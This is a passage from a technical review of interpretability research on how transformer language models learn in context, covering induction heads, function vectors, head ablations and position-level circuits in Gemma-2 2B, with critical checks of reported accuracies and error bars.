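Without the first step, the key at "Dursley" would describe only "Dursley", and the second head would have nothing to match. A standard one-layer transformer therefore cannot form an induction head. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in training, so researchers test for it with a random sequence of tokens repeated once. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time (prefix matching) and makes the model more likely to output it (copying).

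In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, as measured by the token-loss difference (the drop in loss from early to late in a text). They followed 34 models through training. In models with two or more layers, this difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed constant. Induction heads appeared in the same window. The models also began to make the mistakes expected from induction heads. For example, they got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the opening of *Harry Potter*, because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

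Timing alone is weak evidence, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key at one position with the key at the position before, in a proportion that the model learns:

new k_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j−1)

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tested a modified transformer in which each token's attention key also includes information from the previous token's key. An induction head normally relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer for that information. With the modification, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they hadn't done before, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the drop in loss between early and late tokens in the context.

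The case was much weaker for large models, where Olsson and colleagues had no ablations and described their evidence as correlational. They also suggested a possible common cause, that models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

A literal induction head would not answer the running prompt. The last token is a tab, and earlier tabs came before Chisinau, Tbilisi and Dodoma, so the head would promote three wrong capitals. Olsson and colleagues therefore suggested that induction heads in large models also make approximate matches, based on similarity of meaning. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found a head that handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line combines a month or a colour with a fruit or an animal. It put about 65% of its attention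 on earlier lines of the right category, and it also met the definition of an induction head on random tokens. (If approximate matching drives few-shot learning more generally, heads should attend most to the examples that resemble the query, which researchers can test in Gemma-2 2B.)

Approximate matching helps with these lines because the right number already appears in the prompt. "Berlin" doesn't appear in the running prompt, so the head can't copy it even with a perfect match. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Beyond Induction Heads* with a country-capital task, and argue that the model must infer the task itself.

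### A vector that encodes the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used the shuffled-label test to look for heads that carry the task to the last position. The running prompt might become Moldova–Dodoma, Georgia–Chisinau and Tanzania–Tbilisi, followed by Germany. A head's score is the increase in the probability of the right answer when the researchers insert the head's average output from valid country-capital prompts:

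function-vector score = f(p̃ | a := ā_t)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, a the head's output at the last token, and ā_t the average of that output over valid prompts for task t. The expression f(·)[y] is the probability that the model gives to the right answer y. If "Berlin" has a probability of 0.20 on the shuffled prompt and 0.26 after the insertion, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Todd and colleagues averaged the scores over many prompts and tasks and kept the highest-scoring heads, which in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, meant 10 out of 448. The function vector for task t is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

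v_t = sum of ā_t over the selected heads

To test it, they added v_t to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. They tried this on shuffled prompts and on zero-shot prompts, which contain a query but no examples. The table shows accuracy averaged over six tasks, including matching countries with their capitals.

| Model and vector added | Shuffled labels | Zero-shot |
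|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, nothing added | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average of a whole layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, nothing added | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly with ten valid examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. The zero-shot results are more impressive than those with shuffled examples, because a shuffled list of capitals still shows that the answer should be a capital. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% in the zero-shot setting.

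The vector is an average over prompts with many different queries and answers, so it cannot contain "Berlin". Later layers have to combine it with the query, which fits the finding that the vector had much less effect when added in late layers, where little computation remains. Todd and colleagues also found that function vectors often encode the kind of word the task produces, but that this information alone was not enough to rebuild a working vector.

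In the same year, Hendel, Geva and Globerson described task vectors in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), task vectors locate the task in the model's hidden representations, and researchers can insert them into another prompt in much the same way.

The heads behind a function vector attend mainly to the outputs of the examples, which in the running prompt would be Chisinau, Tbilisi and Dodoma. An induction head would attend to the same tokens from the last tab, because each of them follows an earlier tab. Todd and colleagues noticed this resemblance, but found that some of the function-vector heads did not show the induction pattern on other texts with repeated tokens. The two kinds of head can therefore read from the same positions in a few-shot prompt, but an induction head promotes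 the tokens it reads, while a function-vector head writes something that makes the model produce a different token of the right kind.

### Removing each kind of head

Because of this resemblance, removing heads labeled as induction heads may also remove heads that encode the task. Yin and Steinhardt tried to separate the two types in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They did not include a Gemma model, so Gemma-2 2B must be tested separately to determine which heads matter in it.

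They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they fed the model 50 random tokens twice, r_1 to r_50 and then r′_1 to r′_50, and added up the attention that the head puts on the token that induction would predict:

induction score = a(r′_1 → r_2) + a(r′_2 → r_3) + …

Here a(r′_1 → r_2) is the head's attention weight on r_2 when the model processes r′_1. The researchers divided the sum by the head's total attention to get a value between 0 and 1, and averaged over 1,000 random sequences. The score measures prefix matching but not copying because, according to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), earlier pruning experiments suggested that nearly all heads copy to some extent, so copying does little to distinguish induction heads from other heads.

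The other score was the function-vector score described above. Yin and Steinhardt randomly split 37 tasks from Todd and colleagues, using 26 to score the heads and 11 to test the effect of removing heads. They added eight new test tasks, including four variations on the older tasks and four that required the model to track which item belonged with which. This gave 19 test tasks, with 100 prompts each.

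The researchers compared the top 2% of heads on each score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so an overlap of 5–15% is only one to three heads. In the smallest model, which has 48 heads, the top 2% is a single head, so finding no overlap there is weak evidence that the two kinds of head are distinct.

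The top induction heads and the top function-vector heads formed distinct sets, though their scores were related. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on function-vector score. Function-vector heads were slightly deeper in the network on average.

Yin and Steinhardt then ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones and replacing their outputs with averages over the task prompts. They also ablated the same number of random heads for comparison. Ablating function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads did, and the difference was greater in larger models. Ablating induction heads still reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones, which on its own would support the older view that induction heads matter.

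But the more heads the researchers removed, the more the two sets overlapped, so they repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion. When ablating one type of head, they spared the top 2% of the other type. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, ablating the top 10% of heads by induction score removes about 100 of 1,024 heads but spares the top 20 function-vector heads.

With this control, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy. The earlier damage from removing induction heads therefore came mostly from heads that scored high on both measures. The researchers got similar results in the main comparison when they replaced head outputs with zeros or with the outputs of other heads.

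This is good evidence that pure induction heads are not needed for these tasks, as long as the best function-vector heads remain. It is weaker evidence that function vectors fully explain few-shot learning, because the comparison favors function-vector heads. The function-vector score selects heads by their effect on few-shot answers, which the ablations also measure, while the induction score uses only attention on random tokens. Using different tasks for scoring and testing reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

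Function vectors also worked less well in some models. Llama 2 7B and the smallest Pythia model had very low function-vector scores, and in Pythia 2.8B, adding the vector to shuffled prompts did not restore most of the lost accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that function vectors may be stronger when each head has a large output relative to the model's size, but they consider the evidence preliminary.

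### Why the two findings can both hold

These results differ from those of Olsson and colleagues mainly because they use a different measure of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations, again with exclusion, and measured the token-loss difference. On this measure, removing induction heads had more effect than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. Completing repeated sequences lowers the loss late in a text, but it does not help the model produce the answer "Berlin".

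Model size is another reason. Olsson and colleagues' strongest causal evidence came from very small models, and in the smallest model Yin and Steinhardt studied, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy.

Induction heads may still contribute to few-shot learning itself. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested widely used models on abstract pattern recognition and ordinary language tasks. Blocking only the attention that follows the induction pattern reduced performance about as much as ablating the induction heads entirely, or more. They concluded that few-shot learning depends on an approximate form of prefix matching and copying, and not just on other functions of these heads.

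The exclusion control does not fully answer this argument. It leaves intact the heads that score near the top on both measures, so it cannot show what their induction behaviour contributes. The blocking experiment cannot isolate that contribution either. In a prompt with a repeated separator, the induction pattern leads from the last separator to the example outputs. Function-vector heads read from the same positions, so blocking this attention in a head that does both would also remove the information it needs to encode the task. Separating the two roles would require keeping the head's attention fixed and changing only what it writes.

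### How the heads form during training

Induction heads may also matter because function-vector heads develop from them. Yin and Steinhardt measured heads' induction and function-vector scores at eight points in the training of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on, which then declined. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

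During training, few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, and it kept rising afterwards. Fully formed function-vector heads therefore can't have produced the early improvement. Induction heads are the obvious candidate, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. The first is that induction is a simpler early stage, which a model replaces once it has learned to encode tasks. This fits the one-way change, but not the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. The second is that a function-vector head combines induction with another mechanism, and its induction score falls because its attention becomes more varied. In that case, function-vector heads with little induction behaviour should matter less, yet removing them did substantial harm. They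 suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

Minegishi and colleagues provide indirect evidence from a much smaller model. They trained a transformer with two attention layers on an artificial problem with three tasks, where each input has a different label in each task. The prompt shows four labelled inputs and then a query that is not among them. The model stores several possible answers to the query in its weights, just as "Germany" could lead to "Berlin" or "euro", and has to use the examples to determine which task applies. During training, accuracy rose in three sudden steps.

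| Phase | First layer | Second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query attends to itself | Query attends to itself | 30–40% |
| 2 | Query attends to the labels | Query attends to itself | About 75% |
| 3 | Each label attends to its own input | Query attends to the labels | 100% |

In phase 1, the model ignores the examples and in effect guesses among the three tasks. Phase 2 is more surprising, because the model improves by looking at the labels without connecting them to their inputs. The researchers explained this with a simplified version that has two tasks and a different label for each input. The query then has two possible labels. If one of them already appears in the prompt, it belongs to another input, so the other label must be right. With K possible inputs and four examples, their formula for the expected accuracy reduces to

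accuracy = 1/2 + 2/(K − 1)

or about 79% for 8 inputs and 56% for 32. Models restricted to the phase 2 attention pattern matched the predictions almost exactly. This also offers an explanation for earlier findings that language models often do well when the labels in a prompt are random. In the small model, accuracy on shuffled labels rose along with phase 2.

In phase 3, information about each input first moves to its label, and the query then collects it from all the labels. The first step is the same as in an induction head, where a previous-token head connects each token with the one before it. In the second step, an induction head retrieves one label, while the phase 3 circuit combines several. The circuit formed even though this training never rewarded literal copying, since the query was never among the examples. At least in this model, a fully formed induction head was not a necessary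 stage.

When Minegishi and colleagues gave the model two heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, although attention patterns still changed abruptly. They also tested the 48-layer GPT-2 XL on sentiment classification with two examples. Attention from labels to their own texts was highest in early layers, and attention from the query to the labels was higher in middle and later layers. This matches the order in the small model, but they only observed attention averaged over all heads in a layer and did not ablate anything.

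### Heads that work against the answer

The function-vector score favours heads that make the right answer more likely, so it misses heads that respond to the task but make the right answer less likely. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for both kinds of head in three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had four examples, each consisting of two digits and a label, A or B, set by a hidden rule. One family of tasks used comparisons. For example, the label might be A whenever the digits add up to more than 7. In the other family, the label depended on whether the sum was divisible by a certain number.

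Wang first selected heads whose direct contribution to the answer was large or depended on the examples' labels. Wang then compared each head's contribution on two prompts with the same query but different rules, to measure whether it moved the model towards the right label or away from it. Across the six combinations of model and task family, there were 54 cases of heads that supported the right answer (writers) and 27 of heads that opposed it (cancellers). A head could count twice if it appeared in both task families.

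The groups had the expected effects on 500 new prompts. In the 410-million-parameter model on the comparison rules, removing the writers lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both barely changed it. Ablating a group of heads can therefore have almost no effect even when parts of the group strongly affect the answer in opposite directions. This could in principle have happened in the exclusion experiment, where Yin and Steinhardt removed the induction heads as one group.

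The accuracy results are harder to interpret. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero improved accuracy in all six cases, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. But the models started at only 55–61% on these tasks, which have two possible answers. If the digits and rules were drawn evenly, always giving the more common label would score about 61% on the comparison rules and 71% on the divisibility rules, so some of the improvement may come from a shift towards that label. On the divisibility rules, accuracy also rose when Wang replaced the writers' outputs with averages, which should not happen if accuracy there reflects how well the model follows the rule.

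The heads' roles also depend on the task. Wang tested the groups from the 410-million-parameter model on ordinary word tasks. On countries and capitals, removing the cancellers raised the logit of the right answer by 0.14 or 0.23, depending on which family of rules had identified them. On antonyms, removing the cancellers found with the comparison rules lowered that logit by 1.56, so heads that had opposed the right answer in one task strongly supported it in another. Wang did not use the standard function-vector score, so it is unclear how many of these heads belong to the top 2% in the earlier study.

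### Do function vectors survive a change of format?

If a function vector encodes a task such as "give the opposite", it should be much the same however the prompt presents that task. Todd and colleagues found encouraging evidence in GPT-J. Adding the vectors to 20 other prompt templates, with different separators and introductory text, raised average zero-shot accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. In running text, after a phrase such as 'The word "x", means', the model gave the antonym within five tokens 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector, compared with 1.5% without it.

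Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, changed the format more. They used seven relations, including antonyms, translation and cause and effect, and presented each as pairs in English, pairs in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Their models had 7 to 72 billion parameters, more than most in this field.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (almost unrelated in direction) between the pairs and multiple-choice formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means the same direction), even when the relations differed. Much of what a function vector encodes is therefore the format. This remained true when the model had to answer the multiple-choice questions with a word instead of a letter.

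Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads that produced similar outputs for the same relation, regardless of format. They called the sum of these outputs a concept vector. In all four models, none of the top five heads of this kind were among the top five function-vector heads.

To compare the two, the researchers wrote prompts with three antonym pairs, then two English–French translations, then a query. Without intervention, the model usually continues with French. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B assigned 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most probability after the researchers added an antonym vector from each format.

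| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English pairs | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French pairs | "su", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The token "su" is presumably the start of "sucré", French for "sweet". The function vector from French pairs therefore still encodes the antonym relation, but it also encodes the language. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly makes the model output the bracket that begins each answer in that format. Concept vectors were more consistent across formats but usually had a smaller effect, and almost none in zero-shot prompts. They seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests, while function vectors can make the model perform a task without that cue.

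The researchers then checked whether function-vector heads only seemed important because clean and corrupted prompts had always shared a format. They patched head outputs from one format into corrupted prompts of another. In Llama 3.1 70B, the heads with the largest effects still included some of the top function-vector heads and none of the top concept-vector heads, so the same few heads matter in different formats even though they write different vectors. Patching a single head's output from multiple choice into English pairs raised the probability of the right answer by up to 0.23, while the reverse raised it by at most 0.02.

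## By what route does information reach the answer in Gemma-2 2B?

Function-vector heads read mainly from the outputs of the examples, so lower layers must already have brought information about the task to those positions. Bakalova and colleagues traced how this information gets there in Gemma-2 2B and then reaches the last separator. They tested the simple hypothesis that the model processes each example separately and combines the results at the end. This was nearly enough for three of their five tasks. The other two also require information to pass from one example to another.

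### The five tasks

| Task | Example input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | pseudoscarus | pseudoscarus |
| Capitalization | mousse | Mousse |
| Country-Capital | Malaysia | Kuala Lumpur |
| Present-Past | give | gave |
| Person-Sport | Kasey Keller | soccer |

Copying and Capitalization apply one operation to any word, while Country-Capital and Person-Sport require facts stored in the model's weights. Present-Past is in between, because many English verbs are irregular. Bakalova and colleagues took the Country-Capital, Person-Sport and Present-Past datasets from Todd and colleagues, and used random English words for Copying and Capitalization. They split each dataset in two and drew the examples from one part and the query from the other, so the model could not look up the query among the examples.

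### Cutting an edge between two positions

An edge in a position-level circuit stands for everything that one position can read directly from another. To cut the edge y_1 → t_4 in the running prompt, the researchers stop the last separator from reading "Chisinau" but let every other position read it as usual:

1. Run the model on the random-word prompt, in which "nothosaurus", for example, takes the place of Chisinau. Store the keys and values at this position for every layer and head.
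2. Run the model on the original prompt. Whenever a head computes its output at t_4, give it the stored keys and values for y_1 in place of the clean ones.
3. When a head computes its output at any other position, such as y_2, leave the clean keys and values of y_1 in place.

With r_i for the clean residual stream at position i and r′ for the corrupted one at y_1, the head's output at t_4 becomes

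z = p′_(y1) v(r′) + the sum of p′_i v(r_i) over all other positions i

All the weights p′ can differ from the original ones, even at unpatched positions. If the key for "nothosaurus" attracts less attention than the key for "Chisinau", the other positions receive more.

The patch removes only the direct edge. Information about Chisinau can still reach t_4 through Tbilisi if y_1 → y_2 and y_2 → t_4 are both open. To test a circuit, the researchers therefore cut all the edges outside it in the same run, then let the model generate its answer up to the next newline. When the edge is cut, t_4 receives information about a random word instead. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model lacked necessary information or that the random words interfered.

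Some edges always stay open. Each position in the circuit can read from itself, so the tokens of "Kuala Lumpur" can exchange information. The answer tokens can also read from the query and the last separator, because otherwise the model couldn't complete an answer of several tokens.

### Processing each example alone

The first simplification is to cut every edge that involves a separator other than the last one. With ten examples, this lowered accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, and on Person-Sport it raised accuracy by 2 points. In the running prompt, it leaves eight of the 14 positions (four countries, three capitals and the last tab) and 28 of the 91 edges.

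The parallel circuit keeps only seven of these. In general, it consists of three kinds of edge:

- x_i → y_i, from each example's input to its own output
- y_i → t_(N+1), from each output to the last separator
- x_(N+1) → t_(N+1), from the query to the last separator

In this circuit, no pair can affect how the model represents another pair or Germany. Cho and colleagues had proposed a similar route for text classification.

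The table compares this circuit with the full model and with the final circuit Bakalova and colleagues chose for each task, all with ten examples.

| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | Chosen circuit | Edges added to the parallel circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-Past | 99% | 93% | 94% | Between neighbouring inputs and between neighbouring outputs |
| Country-Capital | 88% | 41% | 80% | The same |
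| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% | None |
| Capitalization | 99% | 55% | 97% | From each output to all later outputs |
| Person-Sport | 91% | 80% | 87% | Between neighbouring inputs and between neighbouring outputs |

The parallel circuit nearly matches the full model on Copying and Present-Past, but it loses more than half of the model's accuracy on Country-Capital and nearly half on Capitalization. Going from three examples to ten raised the circuit's accuracy only from 40% to 41% on Country-Capital and from 53% to 55% on Capitalization. If the only problem were that each isolated example gave weak evidence of the task, the extra examples should have helped more.

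### Searching for the missing edges

Something outside the parallel circuit must therefore help. Excluding the separators and the parallel circuit leaves 21 edges in the running prompt. These can be combined in about two million ways, too many to test one by one, so the researchers added them in groups. This table gives the accuracy of each enlarged circuit with ten examples.

| Edges added | In the running prompt | Capitalization | Country-Capital | Present-Past | Copying | Person-Sport |
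|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55% | 41% | 93% | 96% | 80% |
| Inputs to later inputs | Moldova → Georgia | 53% | 81% | 95% | 95% | 88% |
| Outputs to later outputs | Chisinau → Tbilisi | 97% | 61% | 94% | 100% | 82% |
| Inputs to later outputs | Moldova → Tbilisi | 55% | 29% | 91% | 96% | 82% |
| Outputs to later inputs | Chisinau → Georgia | 51% | 82% | 94% | 94% | 83% |

For Capitalization, only the edges between outputs help. They raise accuracy from 55% to 97%, and from 53% to 89% with three examples. For Country-Capital, two groups of edges work about equally well. Accuracy reaches 81% with the edges between inputs and 82% with the edges from outputs to later inputs.

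Bakalova and colleagues chose the edges between inputs because they allow fewer paths. In the running prompt, adding them to the parallel circuit gives 18 chains of edges that end at t_4, while adding the edges from outputs to later inputs gives 29. The full model contains both groups of edges and may use either or both, so the Country-Capital circuit is sufficient but not unique.

Testing whether the input edges are necessary would require cutting them from the full model while keeping the edges from outputs to later inputs. If accuracy held up, the input edges would not be necessary, however useful they are inside the smaller circuit. A drop in accuracy after cutting them from the chosen circuit would not settle the question, because that circuit already excludes the alternative route through the edges from outputs to later inputs.

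The two successful groups do have something in common. Both allow later inputs, including the query, to receive information from earlier examples. This may matter more for Country-Capital than whether the information comes from the countries or the capitals. With only one example, the chosen circuit adds a single edge to the parallel one, from the example's input to the query, because there is no second output to connect. That edge alone doubled accuracy on Country-Capital from 23% to 46%, and on Person-Sport it raised accuracy from 58% to 76%. (What these edges carry is the subject of the next section.)

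Adding edges can also lower accuracy. When Bakalova and colleagues opened the edges from inputs to later outputs, accuracy on Country-Capital fell from 41% to 29%. A circuit mixes clean and corrupted information, and an extra edge changes the mixture without necessarily improving it. A group of edges that has no effect or lowers accuracy on its own might therefore be useful in combination with another group, and a search that adds one group at a time can miss this.

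### From groups of edges to a chosen circuit

The final choice for each task was between the parallel circuit and two versions of it with extra edges. One version added edges from each output to all later outputs. The other added edges only from each input to the next and from each output to the next.

Restricting edges to neighbours makes the circuit much smaller in long prompts. With ten examples, linking every output to all later outputs takes 45 edges, while linking neighbouring inputs and outputs takes 19 in total. Information can still travel further than one example, since a lower layer can move it from Chisinau to Tbilisi and a higher layer from Tbilisi to Dodoma. But each extra step requires another layer, which may be why the restriction lowers the score on Capitalization. With seven examples, the neighbour circuit scored 80%, compared with 91% when outputs could receive information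 from all earlier outputs.

For Copying and Present-Past, Bakalova and colleagues took the simplest candidate that reached 90% accuracy with three examples. No candidate reached that threshold on the other tasks, so they took the one that was most accurate with three and ten examples.

The added edges are the evidence for contextualization, in which the model modifies its representation of one example using information from earlier ones. This evidence is strong for Capitalization and Country-Capital but much weaker for the other tasks. The researchers added no edges for Copying. The added edges raised accuracy on Present-Past from 84% to 93% with three examples, but by only 1 point with ten. They made no difference on Person-Sport with three examples and raised accuracy by 7 points with ten. When the researchers corrupted the edges between inputs in the Present-Past and Person-Sport circuits,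 accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

Even on Country-Capital, the chosen circuit may not be minimal. A circuit with edges between all inputs and none between outputs scored 77% with three examples and 81% with ten, compared with 79% and 80% for the chosen circuit. Corrupting the output edges in the chosen circuit can significantly lower accuracy, but in that circuit each input can receive information only from the one before it. The output edges may be unnecessary when inputs can receive information from all earlier inputs.

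### Other evidence for links between examples

All of these tests interfere with a model that learned to use every edge. Removing an edge might hurt performance only because the model never learned to work without it. Bakalova and colleagues addressed a version of this problem by training small transformers from scratch with some edges closed throughout, so the models could adapt.

The task was linear regression. Each input was a vector x of 20 numbers, each output was the number y = v · x, and the hidden vector v changed from prompt to prompt. A model had to infer v from 10 to 40 examples and apply it to a new input. Models limited to the parallel edges did much better than a random baseline, but the shallow ones did much worse than unrestricted models. Adding edges between inputs reduced the gap, and adding edges between outputs nearly or fully closed it. The links between examples were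 therefore useful even to models that could have learned to do without them. The comparison with Gemma is loose, since these models learned a single numerical task and the restriction mattered most when they had few layers.

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original study, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma-2 2B itself. They set attention to zero between the examples and between the examples and the query. Then they extracted a function vector from the prompt and measured zero-shot accuracy with the vector added.

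On ordinary tasks, the links between examples often made little difference. The researchers split the benefit of these links into two parts, better allocation of attention and better information at the positions that the heads read. Each part contributed less than 5 points of accuracy in 7 of 15 combinations of task and number of examples in Gemma-2 2B, and in 48 of 90 combinations across six models. The links mattered much more in prompts with ambiguous examples.

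These results look weaker than the collapse of the parallel circuit on Country-Capital, but two differences between the experiments could explain this. Wang and colleagues left far more edges open. In the running prompt, their ablated model would keep 31 of the 91 edges, including those through each example's own separators and those from every position to the last tab. They also transferred the function vector into a prompt with no examples before the query. If the links help partly by changing how the model represents "Germany", as the one-example results suggest, a function vector would not transfer that part of the benefit.

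### Does the circuit keep 90% of the accuracy?

Bakalova and colleagues state that their circuits recover at least 90% of the full model's accuracy. Their results for different prompt lengths can be used to check this claim. Each cell gives the full model's accuracy, followed by the chosen circuit's.

| Task | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 7 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
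| Present-Past | 62 / 31 | 96 / 93 | 93 / 75 | 96 / 89 | 99 / 94 |
| Country-Capital | 80 / 46 | 90 / 79 | 85 / 66 | 88 / 74 | 88 / 80 |
| Copying | 99 / 91 | 100 / 91 | 93 / 92 | 100 / 97 | 100 / 96 |
| Capitalization | 39 / 54 | 97 / 89 | 80 / 74 | 98 / 91 | 99 / 97 |
| Person-Sport | 89 / 76 | 86 / 83 | 83 / 76 | 87 / 81 | 91 / 87 |

With ten examples, the claim holds for all five tasks, though only just for Country-Capital, where the circuit keeps 91% of the model's accuracy (80 divided by 88). For Copying, Capitalization and Person-Sport, it holds at every length from three examples up. But the circuit keeps only 88% of the model's accuracy on Country-Capital with three examples, 78% with five and 84% with seven, and only 81% on Present-Past with five.

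The researchers chose their circuits by accuracy with three and ten examples, and circuits chosen this way tend to look better at those lengths than at others. The results for five and seven examples therefore deserve particular weight, because they are the closest the study comes to a fresh test. The circuits generally keep a smaller share of the accuracy there than with ten examples.

The prompts with five examples may also be unusual. In every task, the full model does worse on them than on prompts with three or seven examples, and the dip on Capitalization is too large to be sampling error. Whatever makes these prompts harder could affect a reduced circuit more than the full model. But this would not explain the shortfall on Country-Capital with seven examples.

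The circuit loses accuracy for different reasons in the two tasks. With five examples, cutting the edges through earlier separators lowers Country-Capital accuracy from 85% to 82%, and keeping only the circuit's edges among the rest lowers it further to 66%. Most of the loss therefore comes from omitting other edges among the countries, the capitals and the last tab. On Present-Past, cutting the separator edges accounts for 11 of the 18 percentage points lost, so ignoring separators lowers accuracy more on that task than the results with ten examples suggest.

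With only one example in the prompt, the circuit keeps just half of the model's accuracy on Present-Past, but it does better than the full model on Capitalization, with 54% against 39%. In that case the circuit is just the parallel one, so if the difference is real, some of the edges it excludes must lower the full model's accuracy. Perhaps those edges support a different continuation, such as repeating the query unchanged, which one example rules out less firmly than three do.

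### How precise are these figures?

Each accuracy comes from 100 test prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends treating test questions as a random sample from a much larger set and reporting the standard error next to every score. For accuracy p on n independent questions, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

An accuracy of 80% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 4 points, so a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 72% to 88%. The standard error is largest at 50% accuracy, where it is 5 points.

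This approximation is unreliable near 100%. The formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that answers all 100 prompts correctly, even though a model with a true accuracy of 97% would do so about one time in twenty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that error bars based on the normal approximation are usually much too small for tests of this size. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, gives a range of about 92% to 99% for the Capitalization circuit's 97%.

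Sampling error can't explain the main findings, which are the drop from 88% to 41% on Country-Capital and the rise from 55% to 97% on Capitalization. It does make the finer comparisons uninformative. The difference between 80% and 82% is too small to favor one Country-Capital circuit over the other. The 15-point advantage over the full model with one example is about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive among so many comparisons. Sampling error also makes it uncertain whether a circuit meets the 90% threshold. If the Country-Capital circuit's true accuracy with ten examples were 76% instead of 80%, which is well within the margin of error, it would keep only 86% of the full model's accuracy.

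Comparing two circuits on the same prompts reduces some of this uncertainty, because hard prompts are hard for both. But the formula can understate the uncertainty, because it assumes that prompts are independent, and these share examples. The smallest dataset had only 39 pairs to draw examples from, so with ten examples per prompt, each pair would appear in about a quarter of the 100 prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* notes that allowing for related questions can more than triple the standard error, though shared examples may have a smaller effect here.

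### What the edges do not show

Every MLP still runs, so the circuits don't show where the model retrieves "Berlin". The edge x_4 → t_4 may therefore carry the answer or only information about Germany. It is also unclear whether the parallel circuit fails on Country-Capital because the model can't identify the task or because it can't apply the task to the query.

Cutting an edge also shows only the combined effect of all the heads, even if some of them work against the right answer, as some did in Wang's experiments on Pythia.

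The method also merges layers, so the position-level circuit doesn't show whether information moves from Moldova to Chisinau and then to t_4 in layers 2 and 3 or in layers 12 and 20. It also doesn't show whether the model finishes contextualizing the examples before it starts to combine them, or does both over the same range of layers.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, show that patching all layers can reveal little in some experimental designs. They studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts that label sentences with invented words. They swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, then patched the keys and values from the swapped prompt's label positions into the original run. Patching every layer reproduced the effect of the swap exactly, as it would in any transformer, because the two prompts differ only at those positions.

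One experiment on Llama-3.2-3B changed the class of one sentence and looked for the effect at the label positions by patching a range of layers at a time. The change shifted the model's log-probability margin between the labels by 0.23 in total. Layers 7–13 and layers 14–20 each carried a shift of 0.15, while the first seven and last seven layers carried almost nothing. The effects of separate patches need not add up to the total.

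Bakalova and colleagues' patches aren't trivial in this sense. They corrupt what one position reads from another and leave other routes open, so accuracy isn't guaranteed to fall. But they don't show which layers do the computation either. To find the layers and heads involved, the researchers had to break each circuit's edges down further with gradient-based pruning.

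## What information does each route carry?

The edge from Tbilisi to the last separator could carry the word "Tbilisi", the rule that connects it with Georgia, or just the fact that the outputs are capital cities. The circuit search did not distinguish between these, because an open edge lets all of them through. Bakalova and colleagues therefore ran further experiments inside the chosen circuits. They replaced the activations carried by one group of edges with those from a prompt altered in one respect, and checked whether the model still answered correctly.

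### Changing one property of the examples

The altered prompts keep the layout of the original. This table shows what happens to the pair Georgia–Tbilisi in each of them.

| Altered prompt | The pair becomes | What the prompt keeps |
|---|---|---|
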